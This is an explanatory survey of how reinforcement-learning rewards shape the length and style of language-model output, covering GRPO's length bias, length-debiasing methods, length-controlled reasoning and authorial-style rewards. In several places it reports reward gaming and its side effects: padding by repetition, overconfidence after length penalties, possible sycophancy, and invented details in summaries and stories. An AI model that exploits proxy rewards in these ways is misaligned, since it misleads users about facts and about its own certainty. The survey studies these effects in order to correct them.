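Suppose a group contains two right and two wrong answers, with one short and one long answer of each kind.

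| Response | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.0100 |
| Right, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.0100 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 |

The update penalizes each token of the short wrong answer four times as much as each token of the long one, so wrong answers tend to get longer over many updates. Among right answers, the bias favors shorter ones because each of their tokens gets a larger boost.

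Which tendency is stronger depends on how often the model answers correctly. If one answer in eight is right, most comparisons are among wrong answers and the bias favours longer answers, whereas it favours shorter ones if seven in eight are right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this pattern but reports the effect in GRPO as fairly small, because the positive and negative contributions to each update roughly balance. It reports a larger effect in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a related algorithm that limits updates for whole responses at a time and so leaves out many more tokens.

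Measurements in GRPO vary. *R²PO* (2026) compares a model before and after 100 training steps on 100 school mathematics problems. Correct answers stayed at about 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. The length gap between right and wrong answers is poor evidence of the bias by itself, because it existed before training and hard problems tend to produce answers that are longer and more often wrong. The 5% increase in the length of wrong answers is better evidence, although it is small and was measured early in training. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested the cause more directly with a simpler training method that also spreads the reward evenly over tokens. Training on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone.

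Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant instead of the response's length. In the example above, every token of a wrong answer then gets the same negative weight, so the total penalty grows with length. They also drop the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with both algorithms. Responses grew under both while the reward was rising, but under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented most of this growth and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, with similar accuracy.

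DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily during training. Some of that growth may come from GRPO's division of the loss by response length, though many researchers took it as a sign of more advanced reasoning. The division can't explain all of the growth, since responses also grew under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length.

DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group (*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, 2026). This also gives equal weight to all tokens from responses with the same advantage. But it still gives less weight per token to prompts that draw long responses, and *λ-GRPO* (2025) calls such fixes only a partial solution.

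The problem also occurs outside GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers copied the practice from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text block has the same length. One of the five was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used, so the division may have affected their results too.

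### Separating length from quality in the reward

Other methods try to remove the preference for length from the reward. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and train their sum to predict which response people preferred. Additional loss terms push the length output to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality output to be uncorrelated with it. Another term pushes the weights of the two outputs toward right angles, so that they draw on different features of the text. Reinforcement learning then discards the length output and uses only the quality output as the reward.

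On conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset, ODIN reduced Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy in predicting preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared trained models at similar lengths, GPT-4 and a panel of eight students both preferred those trained with ODIN. Subtracting a fixed penalty per token from an ordinary reward also helped, but less.

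Some bias toward longer responses remained. ODIN's reward model matched people's preference 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer response, but only 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. The ordinary reward model's figures were 86.8% and 39.3%. The bias may remain because ODIN removes the correlation between reward and length across a batch of responses to many prompts, whereas each test compares two responses to the same prompt.

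DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park and colleagues (2024) add a length term to its training objective. With a penalty of α per token, DPO's expression for the reward gains the term α × length(y), so the predicted preference between two responses depends partly on their difference in length. Suppose α is 0.01 and training has just begun, so the policy still matches the reference policy. If people preferred a response that is 100 tokens longer, the length term alone predicts this with 73% probability, so the pair changes the policy relatively little. If they preferred one that is 100 tokens shorter, the predicted probability is only 27%, and the update is about 2.7 times as strong. Ordinary DPO would give both pairs equal weight at this point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that perfect training would lead to the same policy as subtracting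 a fixed penalty per token from the reward implied by ordinary DPO.

A fixed length penalty subtracts the same amount for every token, but a reward model may give higher scores for extra length only up to a point. FiMi-RM (2025) therefore fits a curve to the bias. The method first trains an ordinary reward model, then trains a small model to predict the reward from length alone, and uses the fitted curve to correct the reward model.

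Fitting a curve can also go wrong. Lamparth and colleagues tested a similar method from 2025, which fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval prompts, the method cut the average correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the four most advanced reward models now scored shorter responses higher, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the original one. Because GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt, a correction that nearly removes the correlation across prompts can still push length in the wrong direction.

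### How a small bonus can reverse an update

Another remedy is to add a bonus for brevity during training without changing the reward model. This is fairly safe when answers are either right or wrong, but it can do harm when the scores are close together.

Suppose a reward model scores four responses at 0.80, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.72, and the last two, which are shorter, get a bonus of 0.10. The table shows each score minus the group's mean. This difference has the same sign as the advantage.

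| Quality score | Score minus mean (0.76) | Score with bonus | Score minus new mean (0.81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | +0.04 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| 0.78 | +0.02 | 0.78 | −0.03 |
| 0.74 | −0.02 | 0.84 | +0.03 |
| 0.72 | −0.04 | 0.82 | +0.01 |

All four signs reverse, so training now discourages the two better responses and encourages the two worse ones. The better responses' scores haven't changed, but the bonus has raised the mean above them. If the scores had been 1, 1, 0 and 0, the same bonus would have raised the mean from 0.50 to 0.55 without changing any signs.

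Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³) reverses the sign of an advantage. GR³ divides each quality score by an amount that increases with length. They applied it to stored groups of responses from earlier training runs. On average, it reversed the sign of 11.7% of advantages with graded scores, but only 0.3% when they converted the same scores to 0 or 1.

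### Shaping the advantage instead of the reward

Weng and colleagues avoid these reversals with a method called Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS). It calculates the advantages from quality alone and only then adds a bonus for brevity:

new advantage = quality advantage + strength × shortness

Shortness is zero for any response whose quality advantage is zero or negative. For other responses, it depends on how far their length falls below the average for responses with a positive advantage. A response 25% shorter than that average gets 0.5, and one at least 50% shorter gets the maximum of 1. Responses longer than the average get no penalty. Because the bonus is never negative and only goes to responses with a positive advantage, it can't change the sign of any response's advantage.

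The strength depends on how clearly quality separates the good responses. In the main experiments it was:

strength = 0.6 × spread − 0.3 × gap

The spread is the difference between the highest score in the group and the 25th percentile. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest scores among responses with a positive advantage, capped at the spread. Brevity therefore counts for more when these responses are nearly equal in quality.

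In the example, the 25th percentile is 0.735, so the spread is 0.065. The gap is 0.02 and the strength is 0.033. Suppose the response scoring 0.80 has 500 tokens and the one scoring 0.78 has 300. Their average is 400, so the second response is 25% shorter than average and gets a bonus of half the strength, about 0.017. Its advantage rises from 0.02 to 0.037, close to the longer response's 0.04. The two weaker responses get no bonus, however short they are.

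Weng and colleagues compared QGLAS with GR³ and with Group Relative Length Control (GRLC), described in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano report. GRLC adjusts the reward according to the lengths of the reasoning and the answer, and adds a bonus for the shortest ones if their quality is high enough. The researchers tuned each method to cut length by roughly the same amount, then scored the models on instruction following, difficult prompts and creative writing. The last column shows how much of the improvement from quality-only training each method kept.

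| Model and training | Average score | Average tokens | Quality gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 20.5 | 3,792 | – |
| Quality only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 100% |
| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 75.5% |
| GRLC | 29.1 | 2,877 | 74.9% |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 102.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, original | 43.0 | 6,571 | – |
| Quality only | 60.3 | 7,199 | 100% |
| GR³ | 55.1 | 4,780 | 70.2% |
| GRLC | 54.8 | 4,935 | 68.3% |
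| QGLAS | 60.0 | 4,904 | 98.4% |

On Qwen3-4B, QGLAS beat both alternatives in each of three training runs, but its small lead over quality-only training isn't statistically significant. Stronger settings that cut length by 46% kept only 74% of the gain.

Sign reversals explain only part of why QGLAS keeps more of the gain than GR³. When Weng and colleagues set every reversed advantage to zero in GR³ training, GR³ kept 86.8% of the gain instead of 75.5%, which closes about two fifths of the gap to QGLAS. Adapting the bonus to differences in quality also matters. When they used the same bonus strength for all groups, QGLAS still preserved every sign but kept only 82.0% of the gain.

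The averages also hide a drop in instruction following. On Qwen3-4B, about nine tenths of the net gain from quality-only training came from creative writing, while the instruction-following score fell from 29.2 to 26.9, and to 26.0 with QGLAS. On GLM-4.7-Flash, it fell from 53.0 to 40.1 with quality-only training and to 39.0 with QGLAS. Most of the drop came from the quality reward, which QGLAS does not change.

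### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Removing one bias can also strengthen another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on general requests with GRPO and a widely used reward model, subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They trained the model four times for each value of λ. They tested it on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model must answer in its own words, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For the TriviaQA questions, the model also stated how likely its answer was to be right.

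| Measure | Original model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. The effect is clear only at λ = 8, and its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy there is 29% to 52%. The changes at λ = 4 could be due to chance.

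Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher. But the gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 19 percentage points, 4 from higher confidence and 15 from lower accuracy, and greater confidence alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. A general decline in the quality of the model's written answers would also fit the results, because MMLU requires only a single letter and might not reveal it.

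The penalty was also strong, and a milder one might do less harm. At λ = 8, a response gains 2.7 points by being 34 tokens shorter. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, a 2.7-point gap in its scores means people would prefer the higher-scoring response 94% of the time.

Length can also be tied to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore encourage sycophancy, although the training experiment found no significant change in it.

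### Why a fixed test set cannot reveal the problem

Researchers usually test a correction by scoring a fixed set of responses with the reward model and checking that the scores no longer depend on length. However, the policy learns from its own responses, in which length may correlate with different properties than it does in the fixed set.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. In their example, the reward is the sum of a response's length, expressed confidence and real quality. Only quality matters to the user, and the correction removes length from the sum. With β = 1 and normally distributed features, the correction changes average confidence and average quality, each by minus its correlation with length in the starting model's responses. The table shows four starting models.

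| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

If a model's longer answers tend to be better, rewarding length indirectly improves quality, and removing that reward makes the answers worse. The reward model, the correction and the test responses are the same in all four rows, so every score based on them is also the same. This holds even if the researchers know the true quality of each test response. Adding more kinds of test responses doesn't help, because they still don't come from the trained policy. Substitution here means any shift in a feature irrelevant to quality, including the fall in confidence in the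 third row, provided that quality does not improve.

The proof shows that a fixed test can miss such failures, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also assumes that the test responses come from a source other than the starting model. If they come from the starting model, researchers can estimate the result of training by reweighting them with the formula for the best policy. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely gave.

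Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to train a policy, or at least to choose the best of several responses, and measuring what changes. Researchers should report quality, judged independently of the reward, along with length, confidence and sycophancy. They should test at least two starting models from different families, since the same correction can help one and harm another. They should also report how much the correction changes the spread of the reward scores, because halving every score has the same effect on training as doubling β, even though it leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

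If quality falls, repeating the test with weaker versions of the correction can show why. If a weaker version improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, length probably provided useful information that the correction removed.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works, and none reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. Even full measurements cover only the features that researchers choose to track. Weng and colleagues didn't test QGLAS for factual accuracy or confidence, so it is unknown whether its shorter answers avoid the losses that the plain length penalty caused.

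## Training a model to write to a given length

In the cases described so far, length has changed as a side effect of training, or developers have only wanted to stop it growing. Developers can also train a model to write to a chosen length. The target may be the length of the answer, which matters to the reader; the length of the chain of thought, which takes time and money even if nobody reads it; or an average number of tokens over many prompts, which determines what a service costs to run.

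A program can check all three exactly, but a limit on the chain of thought also restricts how much work the model can do before it answers, and so affects which problems it can solve.

### Summaries of a requested length

Hayato Fujikoshi and Takeshi Okadome compared four length rewards in a paper in the proceedings of IEICE's *20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems* (2025). They used GRPO to train two models with about a billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1b-it, to summarise news articles. Each prompt specified an exact word count, an approximate count, an upper limit, a lower limit or a range.

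A simple reward treats every length in the allowed range alike. If the instruction is "within 100 words", a 30-word summary then earns as much as a 95-word one, although it leaves out far more of the article. Fujikoshi and Okadome therefore tested two rewards that also vary inside the range. For that instruction, the four rewards work out as follows:

| Reward | 30 words | 95 words | 110 words | 200 words |
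|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plateau | 0 | 0 | −10 | −100 |
| Linear | −30 | 0 | −10 | −100 |
| Exponential | 0.74 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The plateau reward subtracts one point for each word outside the range. The linear reward also subtracts half a point for each word the summary is short of 90, which is 10% below the limit. The exponential reward divides the linear reward by 100 and takes the exponential. The linear and exponential rewards therefore rank any two summaries in the same order, but a summary whose length is far off distorts the group's average less under the exponential reward.

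The table shows the results for Llama on English articles. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Reward | All instructions obeyed | Average words outside the range | "Within" instructions obeyed | "Within": average words short of 90% of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 21.2 | 99.0% | 33 |
| Binary | 49.9% | 9.9 | 95.5% | 23 |
| Plateau | 70.5% | 1.7 | 96.5% | 19 |
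| Linear | 59.6% | 2.4 | 56.5% | 0.2 |
| Exponential | 61.2% | 2.1 | 61.5% | 0.4 |

The binary reward helped least, partly because it often gave every response in a group the same score, which left GRPO with no differences to learn from. The untrained model hit the exact word count only 0.5% of the time, so about 98% of groups of four responses would contain no success. The other rewards score a near miss higher than a response that is far from the target length.

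Rewarding closeness to the limit brought summaries almost up to it, but many went over. With the exponential reward, 38.5% of the "within" summaries broke the limit, by about five words on average. The reward allows this because it gives a 30-word summary that obeys the instruction the same score as a 130-word one that doesn't. The exponential reward is better for a reader who wants roughly 100 words, but the plateau reward is better for a form that accepts at most 100. A reward could rank every summary over the limit below every summary within it and still favour the longer of two permitted ones, but the study didn't test this.

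The conflict almost disappeared on Gemma. With the exponential reward, Gemma obeyed about as many instructions as with the plateau reward (57.4% against 57.1%) and wrote summaries closer to the length range. Fujikoshi and Okadome trained each version only once, so small differences between rewards may not be reliable.

None of the rewards depended on the summary's content. When the researchers read the English summaries, they found more names and figures after training, but also more invented details. One article was about a woman's death in a rafting accident, for which a court had convicted four men. Asked for at most 60 words, the trained model wrote 56, invented an age for the woman, and reported that her family was appealing against the verdict, when it was the convicted men who could appeal. The researchers didn't measure how often the model made such errors.

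### Texts of thousands of words

When a request calls for thousands of words, models more often fail by stopping early. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO to write outputs of up to 14,000 tokens. Another model, QwQ-32B, predicts a suitable length range for each request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. The length reward is 1 inside the range. Below the range, it is the length divided by the lower limit, so a 1,350-word essay gets 0.5 in this example. Above the range, it falls steadily to 0 at a maximum length. This reward is also flat inside the range, but the range is so narrow that this matters little.

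A model could reach 3,000 words by repeating nearly the same paragraph. A second reward therefore penalises repetition and checks the format, and a third comes from a reward model trained on people's preferences about writing. Wu and colleagues calculate a separate advantage for each reward and then average the three, so that no reward dominates because of its numerical scale.

They compared versions of the model on Arena-Write, a set of 100 writing requests. A language model judges pairs of responses, and the results determine each version's Elo rating, as in chess. The last column shows a score out of 10 for meeting length requirements on another test, WritingBench.

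| Model | Arena-Write rating | Length score |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no reasoning | 668 | 7.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, reasoning before writing | 1221 | 7.4 |
| The same, after further pretraining on books and reports | 1447 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, for comparison | 1343 | 8.7 |

Ordinary imitation of long texts gave a rating of 964, so reinforcement learning beat imitation only when the model planned before writing. Most of the improvement in length control came from the further pretraining. The judge rated the final model's writing above DeepSeek-R1's, but the final model followed length requirements slightly less well.

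The Arena-Write judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which Wu and colleagues also used to build their writing reward, so it may share that reward's biases. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, LongWriter-Zero also had win rates above 62% against each of six other models, and human annotators preferred it to both models they compared it with. The researchers acknowledge that the writing reward does not check facts in any detail.

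The planning text grew during training and then levelled off. Once a plan is good enough, extending it amounts to drafting the text twice and uses up space the text needs.

### "Think for n tokens"

In mathematics, a longer chain of thought can hold more attempts and more checks, so the choice of length is also a choice about accuracy. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user make that choice. They started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small model that already reasoned at length, and added "Think for n tokens" to each training problem, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They then trained the model with GRPO on this reward:

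reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |n − tokens written|

The resulting model, L1-Exact, aims for the requested length. For users who only want an upper limit, Aggarwal and Welleck trained it further with a different reward to produce L1-Max:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × (0.0003 × (n − tokens written) + 0.5, kept between 0 and 1)

The table applies both rewards to a request for 2,000 tokens.

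| Response | L1-Exact reward | L1-Max reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,000 or 3,000 tokens | −0.3 | 0 |

Under the first reward, missing the requested length by about 3,333 tokens cancels the value of a correct answer. Training responses were limited to about 4,000 tokens, so a miss that large required a very short request and a very long response, or the reverse. A correct answer of the wrong length therefore nearly always earned more than a wrong answer of the requested length. The second reward favours finishing early, and a correct answer that exceeds the limit by 1,667 tokens or more earns no more than a wrong one.

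On mathematics problems, L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the requested length, but responses that were too long offset those that were too short. The root-mean-square error, which does not let them cancel, was 18%. Outside mathematics, the average error was 21% on general reasoning tests and 41% on general knowledge, where long reasoning has little use. Another 500 training steps reduced these errors to 11% and 24%, but slightly lowered accuracy at long lengths.

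Aggarwal and Welleck report that training for length lowered average accuracy by about 1%, compared with the same model trained with a 4,000-token limit and no length instructions. L1-Max matched that comparison model on average, but the loss was larger on the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, the comparison model solved 32.1%, L1-Max 27.3% and L1-Exact 24.8%. The original model, trained with room for 24,000 tokens, solved 40.2%. When asked for only 1,024 tokens, L1-Exact solved 10.2%.

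In one of the paper's examples, the model made an arithmetic error under a tight length limit that it avoided under a looser one. The problem asks for the largest possible real part of an expression with complex numbers, which is 540. When asked for 512 tokens, the model set up the problem correctly and reached the last step, the square root of 104,976 + 186,624, but it added these to get 391,600 instead of 291,600 and answered 625.6. When asked for 3,600 tokens, it got the sum right, checked the square root and answered 540. A single example can't show that the extra length was the cause, but words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in outputs of 4,096 tokens as in those of 512.

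A word limit on a summary restricts what the reader receives. A limit on a chain of thought also restricts the model's computation, because every token is a step of computation and later steps build on what the model has already written. A program can verify that the model used 512 tokens, but not whether 512 were enough for the task.

Training recovers part of the accuracy lost under a short limit. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than S1, a method that cuts reasoning off at the limit or inserts the word "Wait" to prolong it. A model given the limit in advance can choose a solution that fits. The user can also set a higher limit for L1 when a problem turns out to be hard.

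### Shorter reasoning without a requested length

Other developers want reasoning to be no longer than necessary and leave the length to the model. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, reduce the reward for a correct answer according to how long it is compared with other correct answers to the same problem:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × (1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation))

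The mean and standard deviation are those of the lengths of the correct responses to that prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With α at 0.2, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.90, one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.95, and one a standard deviation longer gets 0.85. As long as α is below 1, a correct answer always gets more than a wrong one, which gets 0 whatever its length.

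Comparing response lengths only within a prompt avoids over-penalizing long solutions to hard problems. An extra 1,000 tokens incurs nearly the full penalty on an easy problem whose correct solutions vary by about 100 tokens, but very little on a competition problem whose solutions vary by 5,000. QGLAS, described above, likewise gives its brevity bonus only to good responses.

Arora and Zanette trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for only 100 steps. The model then used fewer tokens, though the savings shrank as the problems got harder. It used about half as many tokens on the school problems of GSM8K with similar accuracy, 30% fewer on MATH with a 1% loss in accuracy, and 16% fewer on AIME 2024, the hardest of the three, with slightly higher accuracy.

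They computed each response's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other responses, without dividing by the standard deviation as GRPO does. When every response to a problem is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, so GRPO's division would make the advantages as large for a small α as for a large one. The division has the same effect on abstention rewards in groups without a correct answer.

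The same thing happens when every response is wrong and the reward penalises the length of wrong answers. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps. All five runs gave correct answers a bonus for brevity, and three also made the reward for wrong answers depend on length. The table shows results on MATH-500.

| Weight of length in wrong answers | Accuracy | Average tokens |
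|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Four of the five runs collapsed into responses too short to solve many of the problems. Lee and colleagues conclude that any continuous length penalty on wrong answers leads to collapse, and that exempting wrong answers from the penalty is necessary but not sufficient to prevent it. These five runs are weak evidence for the first claim, because even if the penalty made no difference, there would be a 40% chance that the one stable run was one of the two without it. However, Lee and colleagues report the same pattern across a wider set of 11 reward designs.

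Their explanation of the collapse is less certain than the collapse itself. They argue that advantages grow without limit as the responses in a group become equally long, but in their example of two wrong responses, the advantages are always +1 and −1. Only the effect of each token of difference in length grows. They also assume that longer wrong answers receive lower rewards, but the formula printed for these runs gives them higher rewards.

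L1-Exact penalises wrong answers for their length too, but Aggarwal and Welleck report no collapse. A likely reason is that their penalty pulls responses towards the requested length instead of always towards zero.

Many other length penalties exist. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) compares its own method with a hard cut-off, a penalty that grows once a response passes a length threshold, one scaled to the shortest and longest responses in the group, and one based on comparing pairs of responses. The developer must choose the strength of most such penalties in advance, without knowing how short the responses will become.

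### A budget over many prompts

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, let the developer set the average length instead and adjust the penalty automatically. For a budget of B tokens, the reward is:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − λ × max((length − B) / B, 0)

After each batch of prompts, the program raises the penalty weight λ if the average response was longer than the budget B and lowers it if the average was shorter. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and λ at 0.2, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens earns a reward of 0.9. If the batch averages 2,600 tokens, λ rises and the same answer earns slightly less in the next batch. Once the average stays within the budget, λ falls to zero and training rewards correctness alone. Because the budget applies to the average, responses to hard problems can exceed it if responses to easy ones are short enough.

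The penalty has two safeguards. A ceiling on λ ensures that a long correct answer always earns more than a wrong answer within the budget, and responses shorter than B get no bonus. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues removed the second safeguard, so that every token saved raised the reward, responses shrank to almost nothing early in training and accuracy fell sharply.

They also trained the model behind L1 with several methods and tested the results on four sets of mathematics problems:

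| Training | Accuracy, four sets | Average tokens | Accuracy, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 | 38.8% |
| GRPO, correctness only | 48.4% | 3,484 | 29.6% |
| L1-Exact | 44.6% | 3,904 | 22.0% |
| L1-Max | 45.4% | 2,231 | 25.1% |
| Arora and Zanette | 47.2% | 3,277 | 32.7% |
| LACONIC, budget 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 | 34.8% |
| LACONIC, budget 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 | 28.1% |

LACONIC with a budget of 2,000 tokens halved the number of tokens and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The comparison is somewhat unfair to L1, which is meant to follow a requested length rather than find the best single length. Training for correctness alone also lowered accuracy, perhaps because training responses were limited to about 4,000 tokens.

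The budget applied only to the training problems. On the tests, the model trained with a 1,000-token budget used 1,643 tokens on average, and 2,665 on AIME 2024. Cutting the budget from 2,000 to 1,000 tokens still lowered the score by 6.7 points on AIME 2024, but by only 1.9 on MATH. Users cannot instruct a model trained this way to reason for longer, as they can with L1.

### When reasoning is too short or too long

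Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, conclude from a survey that more reasoning is not always better, even ignoring cost, and that the best length depends on the task. Much of the earlier evidence came from varying how long a single trained model reasoned. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* instead trained three small models many times, varying the type and strength of the length penalty, and compared the resulting policies.

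In most cases, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7% of problems with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version with no length penalty solved 19.5% with more than 12,000. The one model trained on programming showed a similar curve on programming tests. Accuracy still fell at long lengths when the researchers doubled the token limit for test responses, so running out of room was not the only cause.

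To find the cause, they sampled each problem many times and recorded the most frequent answer. When reasoning was too short, the samples often had no dominant answer, and the most frequent answer was wrong on more problems. When reasoning was too long, the most frequent answer was right on more problems than before, but individual responses differed from it more often.

Suppose a model with medium-length reasoning answers one problem correctly in nine of ten attempts. On a second problem, it is right in two of ten attempts and gives the same wrong answer in five. Its accuracy is 55%, and its most frequent answer is right only on the first problem. With longer reasoning, it might be right six times on the first problem and four times on the second, with its errors scattered among different answers. Its accuracy falls to 50%, but its most frequent answer is now right on both problems. Longer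 reasoning could therefore help someone who samples many responses and uses the most frequent answer, even if it makes a single response less reliable.

Accuracy showed no such peak on AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics tests. As responses lengthened, it rose from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B, with no decline at the longest lengths tried. A length limit tuned on easier problems can therefore cut short the reasoning that harder problems need.

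## Rewarding style

Developers can also reward a model for how it writes. Style here means whatever can vary in a text without changing its content. "The museum opens at nine" and "Doors open at 9 a.m." differ only in style, because both are true under the same conditions.

Hedging is a harder case, because a hedge is a matter of style only if it doesn't affect how sure the reader should be. Otherwise it is part of the claim. Someone who can see a neighbour's headlights shining and says "I think you've left your lights on" is only being polite. But "The drug may cause headaches" is a weaker claim than "The drug causes headaches". A large trial that found no headaches would refute the second more clearly, and a doctor might act on the two differently. A reward for sounding confident can therefore make a model overstate what it knows. Lamparth and colleagues suspected that their length penalty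 had this effect.

### Happier and more vivid stories

In an early experiment with human preferences about style, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). For one version, people chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations, and for another the most "vividly descriptive". About 5,000 choices were enough to train a reward model for each version, and the researchers then used PPO to train GPT-2 on that model's scores.

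Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88% of comparisons for happiness and 86% for description. Collecting 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 did not improve the results. The source of the reward mattered more. In 77% of comparisons, labellers preferred the model trained on human choices to one rewarded by a classifier that recognises favourable Amazon reviews.

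The labellers judged only style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. For the happiness task, they adjusted β to hold the divergence at about 10, so a typical continuation became about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely as before training. Over 24 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

The penalty did not keep the content fixed, and labellers were instructed to consider the mood of events as well as of the narration. In one passage, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. In one of the original model's continuations, they ask to speak to an officer. In a continuation from the trained model, the constable stands up and smiles, pleased to see them. This is harmless in a novel, but the same reward applied to news summaries would favour invented cheerful details.

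### Similarity to an author's prose

Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, trained a model with eight billion parameters to write short stories in the manner of Jane Austen, Charles Dickens, Thomas Hardy or Mark Twain, with a separate version for each author. The reward was:

reward = 0.6 × style + 0.3 × content + 0.1 × completeness

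The style score comes from a judge model that measures how similar the story is to a passage from one of the author's novels. Before training, the judge barely distinguished authors, giving an average similarity of 0.72 to two passages by the same author and 0.66 to passages by different authors. Liu and colleagues trained it on 100,000 pairs of passages from 978 books. Both passages in a pair belonged to the same genre, and same-author pairs came from different books, so the judge could rely less on shared topics and characters. To train the judge to give intermediate scores, they had a language model rewrite some of the sentences. For example, if it had rewritten 30% of each passage in a same-author pair, the correct score was 0.7 instead of 1. After training, the average similarity was 0.68 for same-author pairs and 0.27 for different-author pairs.

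For the content score, another language model rates grammar, clarity, coherence and concision on a scale that ends at 0.9. It halves the rating if the story abandons the requested plot and caps it at 0.2 if the story names the author or the novel, which would be a cheap way to signal the style. The completeness score depends on the length and on a prescribed closing line. The rewards for three invented stories show how much protection this gives:

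| Story | Style | Content | Completeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the plot | 0.60 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Follows the plot but names the author | 0.60 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 |
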